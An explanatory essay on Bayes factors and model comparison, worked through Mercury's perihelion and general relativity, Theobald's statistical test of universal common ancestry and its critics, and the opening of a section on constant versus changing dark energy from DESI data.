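Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves a little further round on each orbit. Seen from Earth, the perihelion advances by 5,599 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for about 5,025 of these, and the gravity of the other planets accounts for 531. Newton's theory of gravity doesn't explain the remaining 43.

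The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier drew attention to the problem with Mercury's orbit in the nineteenth century. He had successfully predicted Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, so he suggested that another unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury. Several people reported seeing Vulcan, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Other astronomers proposed rings of matter around the Sun, or a slightly flattened Sun. In 1895 Simon Newcomb suggested changing Newton's law itself, so that gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r^(2+ε) instead of 1/r². Under this law an orbit rotates by about πε radians per revolution. Mercury completes 415 revolutions in a century, so an ε of about 0.00000016 produces the missing 43 arcseconds.

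Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, predicts an extra advance of 42.9 arcseconds per century in Mercury's perihelion. The calculation uses the speed of light and other quantities that astronomers already knew, and it has no adjustable parameters.

Some astronomers still rejected relativity. In 1921 Charles Lane Poor of Columbia University argued for a ring of matter instead, and gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 ± 1.4 arcseconds per century. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, use Poor's figure to compare general relativity with a "fudged" Newtonian theory, meaning any version with a term that can be adjusted to fit Mercury's orbit, such as Newcomb's exponent.

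### The Bayes factor from Poor's measurement

Astronomers of the time usually quoted the "probable error", a range that contains half of all errors. It equals 0.6745 standard deviations, so Poor's 1.4 implies a standard deviation of about 2.0. Jefferys and Berger assume the errors were normally distributed. Because the advance is continuous, each likelihood is a probability density, the probability per arcsecond at the observed value.

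General relativity predicts 42.9, which is 0.65 standard deviations from 41.6. Its likelihood is

1/(2.0 × √(2π)) × exp(−0.65²/2) = 0.199 × 0.81 ≈ 0.16

The adjusted theory's likelihood can't be calculated without specifying how probable each size of adjustment was before the measurement. Jefferys and Berger reason that small departures from Newton's law were more believable than large ones because the law was well established. The adjustment could move the perihelion forwards or backwards, and an effect of 100 arcseconds or more would also have noticeably disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars. They therefore choose a normal parameter prior for the extra advance, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds.

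Adding the measurement error gives the spread of values that the adjusted theory leads us to expect, √(50² + 2²), or 50.04 arcseconds. Its likelihood is

1/(50.04 × √(2π)) × exp(−41.6²/(2 × 50.04²)) = 0.0080 × 0.71 ≈ 0.0056

Dividing 0.16 by 0.0056 gives a Bayes factor of 28.6, or 14.6 decibels, in favour of general relativity. The measurement is therefore moderately strong evidence for the theory, though Poor published it in an attack on Einstein.

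### Where the penalty comes from

The adjusted theory can fit the data slightly better than general relativity, but it loses when its likelihood is averaged over the parameter prior. With the exponent that reproduces 41.6 exactly, its likelihood is 0.199, and the best-fit likelihood ratio is about 1.2 in its favour. Averaging over the prior reduces 0.199 to 0.0056, a factor of 35. Dividing 35 by 1.2 gives the Bayes factor again, apart from rounding.

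In an exchange reproduced in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the physicist David MacKay calls this reduction the Occam factor, after the medieval philosopher who advised against needless complication. *Bayesian model selection* explains it as a comparison between the range of parameter values a theory allowed beforehand and the range the data still permit. Poor's measurement leaves an effective range of about 5 arcseconds. The parameter prior had put only 2.8% of its probability there, or one part in 35, and the rest on values that turned out to be wrong.

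*Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* gives a simpler example, in which someone rolls a die with 6, 12 or 60 sides and announces a 5. The chance of a 5 is 1/6 for the first die, 1/12 for the second and 1/60 for the third, so the roll favours the six-sided die over the 60-sided one by 10 to 1. A roll of 9 would have ruled out the six-sided die.

The comparison could also have gone against Einstein's theory. With the same error and parameter prior, any measurement below about 37.6 or above about 48.3 would have favoured the adjusted theory. A more flexible theory is favoured if it fits the data sufficiently better. The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz makes this point in a passage that Wagenmakers quotes in *Rosenkrantz on Severity and the Problem of Old Evidence*. The penalty for flexibility also grows with the precision of the data. If Poor's error had been a tenth as large, and the result still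 0.65 standard deviations from Einstein's prediction, the Bayes factor would have been about 290.

Mayo doubts that scientists think this way. In *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, she notes that physicists did not think an adjustable parameter made the Brans-Dicke theory, a later rival to general relativity, less plausible. But the penalty doesn't require them to think so. In a reply to her post, Jefferys describes an adjustable theory as a collection of sub-theories, one for each value of the parameter, which share the prior probability of the whole. A physicist can give the collection the same theory prior as general relativity, and the data will still rule out most of the sub-theories.

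The statistician Andrew Gelman, in his exchange with MacKay, has a different reservation, which is that he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model. That makes sense in subjects where every model is a crude approximation and another parameter usually makes it more realistic. The objection is weaker here because general relativity fixes the number and could be exactly right about it.

### Other choices of parameter prior

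The standard deviation of 50 arcseconds is a rough guess, and the penalty depends on it. We can repeat the calculation with other widths:

| Standard deviation of the parameter prior (arcseconds) | Bayes factor for general relativity |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | about 17,000 |
| 20 | 69 |
| 42 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 28.6 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 500 | 203 |

A narrow prior makes an advance as large as 41.6 arcseconds very improbable, while a wide one spreads its probability over too many other values. Among normal priors centred on zero, the one that most favours the adjusted theory has a width of about 42 arcseconds, and it still gives a Bayes factor of 27.76 in favour of general relativity.

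An opponent of the adjusted theory could make the Bayes factor as large as they liked by claiming to have no idea how big the adjustment might be and widening the prior to match. The factor of 203 comes from a prior that gives weight to shifts of several hundred arcseconds, although astronomers had already ruled them out.

The narrow priors correspond to an argument that Harold Jeffreys made in reply to Poor in 1921, that there was too little matter near the Sun to form the necessary ring. Jeffreys (no relation to William Jefferys) was a Cambridge scientist who later helped to found modern Bayesian statistics. His argument means that the prior for the ring theory's parameter should be concentrated on small effects, which makes the Bayes factor against the theory much larger.

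The prior might also have a different shape. Jefferys and Berger give a lower bound for every prior that is symmetric about zero and falls away on both sides. If the measurement lies D_E standard deviations from Einstein's prediction and D_F from zero, the Bayes factor is at least

√(2/π) × (|D_F| + √(2 ln(|D_F| + 1.2))) × exp(−D_E²/2)

With D_E = −0.65 and D_F = 20.8, this is 15.0. The prior least favourable to Einstein gives equal probability to every advance between about −46 and +46 arcseconds and none to any outside that range. It covers the observed value while putting as little probability as possible on larger ones.

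Someone who rejects the symmetry can get a Bayes factor below 15. A flattened Sun, for example, can only push Mercury's perihelion forwards. If we move all the probability to advances between 0 and 46 arcseconds, the Bayes factor halves to about 7.5. A prior concentrated at 41.6 would even favour the adjusted theory slightly, but nobody could have justified that prior without first seeing the measurement. For Mercury, reasonable parameter priors therefore change how strongly the evidence favours general relativity, but not whether it does. In the dispute over whether dark energy is constant or changing, they can change which theory the evidence favours.

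### Reporting to readers with different priors

Poor and Einstein would not have agreed on the probability of general relativity before taking Mercury's motion into account. The table shows how probable general relativity becomes for readers who start with different probabilities for it, using the factor of 28.6 and the lower bound of 15. It assumes that either general relativity or the adjusted theory is true.

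| Prior for general relativity | Posterior with a factor of 28.6 | Posterior with a factor of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 22% | 13% |
| 10% | 76% | 63% |
| 25% | 91% | 83% |
| 50% | 97% | 94% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The blog post *Ockham's Razor* (2012) works through the same example with Newcomb's exponent as the adjustable term. When the prior for general relativity falls from 50% to 10%, the posterior falls only from 97% to 76%. The post calls this remarkable and concludes that reasonable priors seldom affect the outcome badly. That is too optimistic, because the odds of readers with those two priors still differ by a factor of nine, and a reader who started at 1% should still think the adjusted theory more likely.

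Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, describes the Mercury case as a collapse in the probability of Newton's theory. Poor's measurement alone doesn't produce that collapse unless the reader was already sympathetic to Einstein. Astronomers used other evidence to eliminate the Newtonian explanations one at a time. They failed to find Vulcan, and Jeffreys argued that the ring lacked matter. According to Jefferys and Berger, existing evidence had also ruled out an arbitrary change to Newton's law.

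Authors can also start with a posterior and calculate the prior it requires. A posterior of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Dividing 19 by the factor of 28.6 gives prior odds of 0.66 to 1, or a prior of about 40%. Readers who would have put general relativity below 40% should not be 95% sure of it on this evidence. With the lower bound of 15, the required prior rises to 56%. With the factor of 28.6, even odds require a prior of only 3.4%, and a posterior of 99% requires 78%.

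Statisticians call this reverse-Bayes analysis. I. J. Good suggested the idea in 1950, and Robert Matthews and Leonhard Held have since developed it for use in medical research. Good applied similar reasoning to the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson, 2017) quotes his warning that the equation's initial probability seems irrelevant because the evidence for it is so strong, but that people are assuming this probability was not too low. Good suggested a threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰.

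The reverse calculation spares readers from having to invent an exact prior. Deciding whether general relativity deserved a prior above or below 40% is easier than deciding between 20% and 25%. An author could write that Poor's measurement favours general relativity over an adjustable Newtonian theory by 28.6 to 1 with a normal parameter prior of 50 arcseconds, and by at least 15 to 1 with any symmetric prior that falls away from zero. The author could then add that 95% confidence in general relativity requires a theory prior of 40% in the first case, and 56% if the ratio is only 15 to 1.

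### Evidence that was known before the theory

Astronomers had known about Mercury's unexplained motion for decades when Einstein completed his theory. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that this creates a difficulty for Bayesians. If a fact is already certain, its probability is 1, and so is its probability given either general relativity or Newton's theory. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so Mercury's motion provides no evidence for either theory. Yet physicists generally regard it as some of the best early evidence for general relativity.

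Jefferys (2007), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, replies that a likelihood depends on what a theory implies, regardless of when anyone made the observation. Newton's unadjusted theory implies that Mercury has no unexplained advance. If astronomers' certainty about the advance gave it a probability of 1 under that theory, the theory would imply the motion that contradicts it. Jefferys argues that Glymour put the evidence into the background knowledge and then tried to learn from it again, which shows only that nobody can use the same evidence twice.

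Jefferys also imagines a friend who agrees with Glymour about everything but has never heard of Mercury's anomaly. When the friend learns about it, he applies Bayes' rule and becomes more confident in general relativity. He and Glymour now have the same information, but by Glymour's reasoning they should hold different opinions.

This reply gives the 0.16 and the 0.0056 a clear meaning. They are the densities that each theory, together with the error curve and any parameter prior, gives to a reading of 41.6. They would be the same if astronomers had first measured Mercury's orbit in 1921.

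The theory's prior still has to exclude Mercury's motion, which is difficult. Howson proposed removing the old evidence from a person's knowledge and asking how much they would change their odds if they learned it now. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, points out that the evidence may be hard to separate from other things the person knows, that their belief in it may have grown gradually, and that the theory might never have been developed without it. These difficulties affect anyone who uses the table of posteriors. A reader who thinks highly of general relativity partly because it explains Mercury's motion would count that evidence twice if they multiplied their present odds by 28.6.

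Howson later gave up this proposal, along with the view that probabilities measure personal belief. He now treats them as relations that hold between statements regardless of what anyone knows. Using the figures available in 1915, an observed advance of 45 ± 5 arcseconds and a prediction of 43, he finds a very large likelihood ratio for general relativity. If the 5 is a standard deviation and the errors are normal, the ratio exceeds 10¹⁷. But he compares general relativity with unadjusted Newtonian theory, which he calls the only serious alternative of the time, although astronomers had been proposing adjustments since Le Verrier. Against Jefferys and Berger's adjustable theory, the 1915 figures give a Bayes factor of only about 14.

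Daniel Garber offered a different solution in 1983. Einstein already knew how Mercury moved, but in 1915 he discovered that his theory implied this motion, and the discovery could raise his confidence in the theory. Standard probability theory cannot represent such discoveries, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Garber showed how to relax that requirement, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey added conditions under which the discovery must raise the theory's probability. Sprenger criticises one of these conditions. If a theory seems equally likely to imply the evidence or to contradict it, the condition requires that learning it implies the evidence at least double the theory's probability, which is impossible if that probability started above 50%. Howson objects more fundamentally that Garber treats a mathematical fact as the evidence for a theory of gravity,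 while physicists take the evidence to be Mercury's motion.

Garber and Jefferys mostly answer different questions. Garber's approach helps explain why Einstein became more confident in 1915. Jefferys explains why Mercury's motion still favours general relativity today, which is what a reported Bayes factor has to express.

Mayo thinks the date of the evidence matters less than how the theorist used it. Someone who builds a stock-market formula from last year's prices deserves little credit when it matches them. She considers Mercury's motion a good test because it was long known and every earlier attempt to explain it had been contrived. Jefferys agrees about the stock market but says that Einstein's prediction "just fell out" of his theory. Mayo suspects that Einstein did use the known motion, and she is partly right. He abandoned an earlier version of his theory partly because it gave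 an advance of only 18 arcseconds.

The final theory still had no constant that Einstein could tune to Mercury, so its likelihood remains 0.16. Any adjustment for the other equations he tried belongs in the theory's prior probability. If he could have chosen among many equally plausible sets of equations, each set should get only a share of the total prior probability.

### Evidence since Poor's measurement

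The Bayes factor of 28.6 holds only if astronomers correctly accounted for everything else that turns Mercury's orbit. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke reported that the Sun was flattened enough to cause about 4 arcseconds of the advance per century. Subtracting 4 from Poor's 41.6 leaves 37.6, which lowers the Bayes factor to 1.0. Dicke's result would have favoured the Brans-Dicke theory, which he had helped to develop, but the Sun turned out to be much too round to cause that much of the advance.

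Astronomers now measure Mercury's orbit far more accurately by timing radio signals to spacecraft, as *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft* describes. Another spacecraft, BepiColombo, reached Mercury on 21 November 2026. In *After More Than 8 Years and Nine Flybys, Bepi-Colombo is Orbiting Mercury*, Gough (2026) expects its scientific work to begin in April 2027.

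Most of today's evidence for general relativity comes from elsewhere. In *GWTC-5.0*, the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (2026) tested the theory with gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime, from 168 mergers of black holes or neutron stars and found no evidence for physics beyond it. In one analysis of the newly merged black holes, the theory's prediction lay in the tails of the combined results. The collaborations think this may be due to the limited number of events.

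They also examined the waves' polarization, the pattern in which a passing wave stretches and squeezes space. General relativity allows only certain patterns. The Bayes factors in its favour ranged from about 8 to about 3 × 10¹⁹, depending on the alternative.

We can't multiply these factors by 28.6, because they compare general relativity with rivals that also predict gravitational waves. In Newtonian gravity, a change in one object's position affects every other object instantly, so there are no gravitational waves for any exponent, and choosing ε to match Mercury's orbit doesn't explain the waves from 168 mergers.

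## A common ancestor for all life against separate origins

In 2010 a biochemist multiplied thousands of small pieces of evidence from protein sequences into a ratio of at least 10²⁸⁶⁰ to 1 in favour of universal common ancestry, the theory that everything now alive on Earth descends from one ancestral species. By comparison, Poor's measurement of Mercury's orbit, a single piece of evidence, gave a Bayes factor of 28.6. Other biologists then showed that the biochemist's method can also give enormous ratios for sequences that have no common ancestor, though almost none of them doubted universal common ancestry.

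Universal common ancestry allows life to have begun more than once, as long as the other origins left no separate descendants. In 1859, Charles Darwin committed himself only to at most "four or five progenitors" for animals and about as many for plants, and he suggested a single ancestor for all life by analogy.

Molecular biology later supplied much better evidence. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* lists the genetic code, the machinery that builds proteins, the use of the molecule ATP to carry energy, and the fact that amino acids, which can be left- or right-handed, nearly all have the same handedness in living things. The genetic code matches each triplet of DNA letters to an amino acid, and almost all organisms use the same code. Delaye (2024), in *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, considers the molecular evidence sufficient.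 Biologists now mostly argue about what the ancestor was like.

### Strong evidence without a number

Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, work out the likelihood ratio for a trait that two species share. Let p be the probability that a species has the trait, whatever its ancestry. If the two species had a recent common ancestor, the second almost certainly has the trait if the first does, so the probability that both have it is about p. If they had separate ancestors, the probability that both have it is p × p. The ratio is therefore about 1/p in favour of common ancestry. Whales and fish both have streamlined bodies, but fast swimmers are likely to evolve them whatever their ancestry, so p is high and the similarity is weak evidence.

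For the genetic code, p is hard to estimate. In 1963 Ralph Hinegardner and Joseph Engelberg argued that almost any change to the code would be lethal, so the number of codes should equal the number of original ancestors. Carl Woese objected that chemistry might push every form of life towards the same code. To use invented figures, the ratio would be only about 2 if chemistry gave this code a probability of one half, but about a million if it were one of a million equally likely codes. Theobald (2011), in *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure*, points out that biologists cannot calculate the real ratio because they have no mathematical model of how genetic codes evolve.

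### One family tree or several

They do have models of how proteins evolve. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and mutations occasionally replace one kind with another. In *A formal test of the theory of universal common ancestry* (2010), Douglas Theobald used these models to compare 23 proteins found in all three domains of life: bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled microbes) and eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. He took the protein sequences from four species in each domain, including humans, yeast and the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Lined up side by side, the sequences had 6,591 positions, or sites.

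In Theobald's test, common ancestry means that one family tree connects all 12 species, and separate origins means that the species fall on two or more unconnected trees. The closest competing hypothesis puts bacteria on one tree and archaea and eukaryotes on another. Amino acids change at random along the branches of every tree. Unconnected trees are independent, so their joint likelihood is the product of their separate likelihoods.

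Theobald scored the hypotheses in three ways. One score is the best-fit likelihood ratio, in which the main adjustable parameters are branch lengths and rates of change. Another is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which in effect divides each hypothesis's best-fit likelihood by e (about 2.718) for every adjustable parameter. The last is the Bayes factor. He reported natural logarithms, which convert into these ratios in favour of a single tree:

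| Rival hypothesis | Best-fit likelihood ratio | Ratio with AIC penalty | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bacteria arose separately | 10²⁸⁵³ | 10²⁸⁶⁰ | 10²⁹⁹² |
| All three domains arose separately | 10⁵⁷⁹⁸ | 10⁵⁸¹³ | 10⁶⁰²¹ |
| Humans arose separately from all other life | 10⁶⁰⁹⁷ | 10⁶¹⁰⁵ | 10⁶⁰⁸¹ |

Theobald wrote that universal common ancestry is at least 10²⁸⁶⁰ times more probable than its closest competitor, and the press repeated the figure. Describing common ancestry as that much more probable assumes that the two hypotheses started at even odds.

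Microbes sometimes pass genes to unrelated microbes, so different genes can have different histories. Theobald therefore also tested a version of common ancestry in which each of the 23 proteins has its own tree connecting all the species. The AIC favored this version over a single tree for all the proteins by about 10¹¹⁴³ to 1. The single-tree hypothesis, which had been favored over separate origins by 10²⁸⁶⁰, was therefore almost certainly wrong in its details by the same measure. Common ancestry was still favored over separate origins, by about 10³⁴⁸⁹, when both could use a different tree for each protein.

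### How thousands of sites multiply

Larget, Ané and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical evidence for common ancestry*, illustrate the arithmetic with ten DNA letters, TGTGTCTCAC, from the start of a gene that humans and chimpanzees share. The letters are identical in the two species. One of the ten is A, three are C, two are G and four are T, so the probability of drawing this sequence at random from letters with those frequencies is

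0.1 × 0.3³ × 0.2² × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.0000028

The sequence had to arise by chance only once if humans and chimpanzees have a common ancestor, but twice if they have separate ancestors, which squares the probability. The likelihood ratio is about 360,000 in favour of common ancestry, or a factor of 3.6 per letter.

Distantly related species match less often, and their mismatches count against common ancestry. Suppose that all 20 amino acids are equally common, and that each site has a 40% chance of having escaped change in both species since their common ancestor. If a site has changed, the two amino acids still match 5% of the time by luck. Matches then have a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 43%, under common ancestry and 5% under separate origins, so each match contributes a ratio of 8.6. Each mismatch contributes 0.57/0.95, or 0.6. A stretch of 100 sites with 43 matches gives

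8.6⁴³ × 0.6⁵⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷

Theobald's 6,591 sites contributed an average factor of about 2.7 each, or 1.4 bits. Two heads in a row would be stronger evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair, but multiplying the factors for all the sites gives a likelihood ratio with more than 2,800 digits.

This multiplication requires the sites to change independently, which is only roughly true of amino acids that touch each other in a folded protein. Even if the sites came in groups of ten that always changed together, the exponent would be about 285. An error in modeling separate origins that affects every site is more serious, because it is multiplied across the sites. If a better version of separate origins made the amino acid at each site 2.7 times as probable on average, the ratio would fall to about 1.

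### Similar proteins without a common ancestor

A better version of the separate-origins hypothesis could start from the fact that proteins with the same job may need similar sequences. Koonin and Wolf (2010), in *The common ancestry of life*, built artificial sequences to see how the test handled such similarity. They recorded how often each amino acid occurred at each of 5,242 sites in real proteins. To make an artificial site, they picked one of these records at random and drew 20 amino acids from it independently, one for each of 20 sequences. They repeated this until the sequences were 200 sites long, and made 100 such sets. The sequences in a set resembled one another because the amino acids at each site were drawn using the same frequencies, but none was copied from an ancestor.

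Koonin and Wolf then split each set in half and compared one tree for all 20 sequences with a separate tree for each half. The single tree fitted better all 100 times. Multiplied together, the ratios came to about 10²¹⁹⁹³ in favour of a common ancestor, although the sequences had none. When they combined halves from different sets, which did not resemble each other, separate trees fitted better.

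Suppose, for example, that only two of the 20 amino acids work at each site, and that the working pair varies from site to site. Two unrelated proteins will then match at about 50 sites out of 100. An analyst who doesn't know about the restriction, and uses the ratios of 8.6 and 0.6 from above, gets 8.6⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10³⁵, in favour of a common ancestor. If the analyst includes the restriction in both hypotheses, a match has a probability of 70% under common ancestry and 50% under separate origins. The ratio for a match falls to 1.4, and the ratio for a mismatch is still 0.6. The result for the same 100 sites is then 1.4⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰, which is about 6,000 to 1 in favour of separate origins.

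The likelihoods in Theobald's test are correct for the hypotheses he wrote down, but his "separate origins" hypothesis also assumes no shared preferences at individual sites. William Martin, who reviewed Koonin and Wolf's paper, called this hypothesis a straw man because no biologist thought that such similar proteins had arisen by chance.

### The effect of lining up the sequences

In *Some Problems in Proving the Existence of the Universal Common Ancestor*, Yonezawa and Hasegawa (2012) applied the test to two mitochondrial genes, *cytb* and *nd2*, which code for different proteins and have no apparent relationship. They used 1,038 DNA letters of each gene from a cow, a deer and a hippopotamus. The best available model gave a ratio of about 10¹² to 1 in favour of a common ancestor for the two genes.

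Theobald had a good answer to this result, which Yonezawa and Hasegawa first published in 2010. In these genes, the second letter of a triplet is often T and the third is often A, so unrelated genes match more often than the model predicts. When Yonezawa and Hasegawa translated the DNA into amino acids, their best model favoured separate origins by about 180,000 to 1.

They had compared those sequences without aligning them. Proteins gain and lose amino acids as they evolve, so biologists normally use a program that inserts gaps to bring similar stretches together. Aligning two unrelated sequences makes them look more alike, and the program inserts more gaps if its settings penalise them less. Yonezawa and Hasegawa's results for the same two proteins, under the same model of amino acid change, show how much this matters:

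| Treatment of the sequences | Likelihood ratio with AIC penalty |
| --- | --- |
| No alignment | 180,000 to 1 for separate origins |
| Standard alignment | 1.3 to 1 for separate origins |
| Alignment with a very low penalty for gaps | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for a common ancestor |

de Oliveira Martins and Posada (2014), in *Testing for Universal Common Ancestry*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They simulated four bacterial and four eukaryotic sequences evolving on unconnected trees, with 6,591 sites and rates of change taken from Theobald's data. They did this 200 times. Before alignment, the test correctly favoured separate origins in all 200 cases. After alignment, it favoured a common ancestor in all 200, although the program had added only 7% to 11% of gaps. Theobald's own data came from a more careful alignment, from which other biologists had removed the doubtful regions.

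But removing doubtful regions also makes the remaining sequences look more alike, and the 23 proteins were in the data set because a search for similar sequences had found them. In *Infinitely long branches and an informal test of common ancestry* (2016), de Oliveira Martins and Posada simulated unrelated sequences and kept only the sites that matched best. The test favoured a common ancestor whenever these sequences matched at more than 44% of the remaining sites on average. If a calculation ignores how the data were selected, similarity produced by the selection is counted as evidence for common ancestry.

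### How much of the test survives

Theobald's 2011 reply relies mainly on the pattern of similarities. Descent from a common ancestor produces groups within groups. A human protein should resemble a fruit fly's more than a yeast's, and a yeast's more than a bacterium's, and the same grouping should appear at many sites. Koonin and Wolf's artificial sequences have no such groups. Theobald therefore added their method of generating sequences to the test as a separate hypothesis, in which each site has its own amino acid frequencies and no tree relates the sequences.

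This hypothesis beat common ancestry by a Bayes factor of about 10⁵⁴ on the artificial sequences, but lost to it by about 10¹⁰⁶¹¹ on the real proteins, where it also did much worse than separate origins. Theobald showed that similarity without a tree cannot explain the real proteins, answering Koonin and Wolf, who had called the original result "a trivial consequence of significant sequence similarity".

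However, the new rival was also weak. It treats all 12 species as unrelated, so it cannot explain why humans resemble fruit flies more than bacteria. Nobody in the dispute had suggested that humans and flies arose separately. It also uses 19 adjustable parameters for each site, or about 125,000 in total, to fit about 79,000 amino acids, so it incurs a huge penalty for flexibility. A fairer rival would give each domain its own tree and let the first sequences on those trees resemble one another because the proteins did the same jobs. Theobald did not test that combination and acknowledged that he had not tested every possible model.

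Theobald also argued that Koonin and Wolf's sequences did in effect have a common ancestor, because a tree whose branches all spread from one point could have produced them. De Oliveira Martins and Posada correctly answered in 2016 that such a tree could have done so only if its branches were infinitely long. On an infinitely long branch, every site has changed so often that nothing remains of the ancestor, which is what separate origins means in Theobald's test.

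Theobald's defence against the alignment problem is stronger. He shuffled the real sequences, realigned them and ran the test again. Common ancestry scored higher by hundreds of log units, compared with thousands for the real data, so he estimated that alignment error made up at most about 10% of the real data's score. Subtracting 10% would still leave a likelihood ratio of more than 10²⁵⁰⁰. De Oliveira Martins and Posada object that likelihoods from two different alignments are not comparable, so the subtraction has no exact meaning.

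A better method treats the alignment as unknown. The program BAli-Phy averages over possible alignments, much as a Bayes factor averages over the values of a parameter. When Theobald repeated his test with it, allowing each protein its own tree, he got similar results. De Oliveira Martins and Posada tried BAli-Phy on 100 simulated sets of unrelated proteins, and it correctly favoured separate origins in 86, wrongly favoured a common ancestor in 12 and was inconclusive in two. They warn against taking the size of its Bayes factors literally, because the method of averaging is unstable. Alignment therefore probably didn't produce Theobald's result, but BAli-Phy doesn't correct for similarities that arise because proteins do the same job.

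### Later tests

In *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, White, Zhong and Penny (2013) took two groups of species, such as 44 from one major branch of flowering plants and 24 from another, and aligned each group's protein sequences separately. They then estimated each group's ancestral proteins without using data from the other group. If the groups share an ancestor, these reconstructed proteins should resemble each other more than the proteins of living members do, because the reconstructed ancestors lived closer to the time when the groups split.

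White and colleagues found this pattern in eight comparisons covering plants, animals and birds. The combined probability of such a strong result by chance was about 10⁻¹³², which is a p-value, not a likelihood ratio. The pattern disappeared when they deliberately compared unrelated genes. The test did not compare the three domains, and it does not rule out that two groups began separately with similar proteins and then diverged, which would produce the same pattern. White and colleagues reply that such a theory would need far more parameters than evolution does.

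Larget and colleagues accounted directly for shared function by using a model much more favorable to separate origins. Each site has its own probabilities for the four DNA letters, estimated from the species themselves, and the letters of each group's ancestor follow those probabilities. If every species has the same letter at a site, the model predicts that letter with certainty. The ten letters that humans and chimpanzees share then give a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 360,000, and only sites that vary between species can count as evidence.

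They applied the method to 34,860 sites in 178 species of primates. The data still favored a single tree, by a factor of about 10¹²⁵ over separate origins for the two main branches of primates and about 10⁴⁵²⁹ over separate origins for each of 16 families. In a related calculation, they estimated that separate ancestors of the two branches should have differed at about 3,400 sites, even allowing for the preferences at each site, but the real data implied only about 1,100 differences.

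Common ancestry can therefore explain the data better than a rival hypothesis that allows for shared function, at least among primates. The exponent is much larger for the 16 families than for the two branches mostly because 16 separate origins explain the data worse than two do.

### Why confidence did not depend on the ratio

The critics who showed that the test could give huge ratios to unrelated sequences did not become less confident in common ancestry. Koonin and Wolf called the evidence for it overwhelming in the same paper. De Oliveira Martins and Posada stressed that they were not denying that Theobald's proteins share an ancestor. Yonezawa and Hasegawa thought the question was formally still open but accepted that the circumstantial evidence was strong. If their confidence had come from the ratio of 10²⁸⁶⁰, discrediting that ratio should have returned them to their prior odds.

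Theobald told Scientific American that he "really didn't know what the answer would be" when he started. David Penny, a co-author of the later test on plants and animals, was less surprised. *All present-day life arose from a single ancestor*, a Science News report, says he was pleased that the unity of life had "passed a formal test". David Baum, who worked with Larget on the primate study, found only three earlier papers that had proposed statistical tests of common against separate ancestry. He thinks there are so few partly because journals want new discoveries and scientists already accept common ancestry, and partly because biologists fear that testing separate origins would make creationism look like science.

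Koonin and Wolf's own argument against separate origins is based on how proteins work. In the few known cases where unrelated proteins evolved similar sequences, only a handful of important amino acids came to match. For about 10% of known enzyme functions, different organisms use proteins with no detectable similarity, so a function seldom requires a particular sequence. More than 100 proteins seem to go back to the common ancestor, and if life had separate origins, all of them would have had to converge along their whole length.

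Theobald left out a rival that someone can always propose, which is separate origins with whatever preferences at each site would make the sequences similar. This hypothesis may predict the data nearly as well as common ancestry does. If so, the case against it has to rest on its low prior probability, as with Lorentz's ether. Koonin and Wolf's evidence about enzymes is a good reason to make that prior very low, but nobody could use it to justify an exponent in the thousands.

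If the alignment and the model of protein change are sound, the 23 proteins favour a single tree over two trees whose first sequences had no shared preferences, with a likelihood ratio of about 10²⁸⁶⁰. Because those assumptions could be wrong, the usable ratio is far lower. For readers who want to know whether bacteria and humans are related, the shared genetic code and the rarity of convergent proteins are more informative, even though neither is quantified.

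## Constant against changing dark energy

Cosmologists have not agreed on whether dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is constant or changes over time. In 2025, a large galaxy survey combined with other data, including supernova observations, gave a best-fit likelihood ratio of about 36,000 to 1 in favour of change. The Bayes factor for almost the same data was only about 28 to 1. Without the supernova data, the best-fit ratio still favoured change by about 520 to 1, but the Bayes factor slightly favoured constant dark energy.

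### The two models

In the standard cosmological model, about 70% of the universe's energy is dark energy and most of the rest is matter. Each cubic metre of space contains the same amount of dark energy, however much space expands.

Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. The density stays constant only if w is always −1. If w is higher, dark energy thins out as space expands, and if w is lower, it becomes denser. The rival model lets w change:

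w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to its present size, w₀ is the value of w today, and wₐ sets how much w has changed. Constant dark energy is the special case in which w₀ is −1 and wₐ is 0, so the changing model can always fit the data at least as well as the standard model.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, uses 5,000 optical fibres to record the light of many galaxies at once. Its second data release covers three years of observations and more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Because of sound waves in the hot early universe, galaxies are slightly more likely to be about 500 million light years apart than they would be by chance. Astronomers measure how large this distance appears in nearer and more distant parts of the universe to work out how fast space was expanding at different times.

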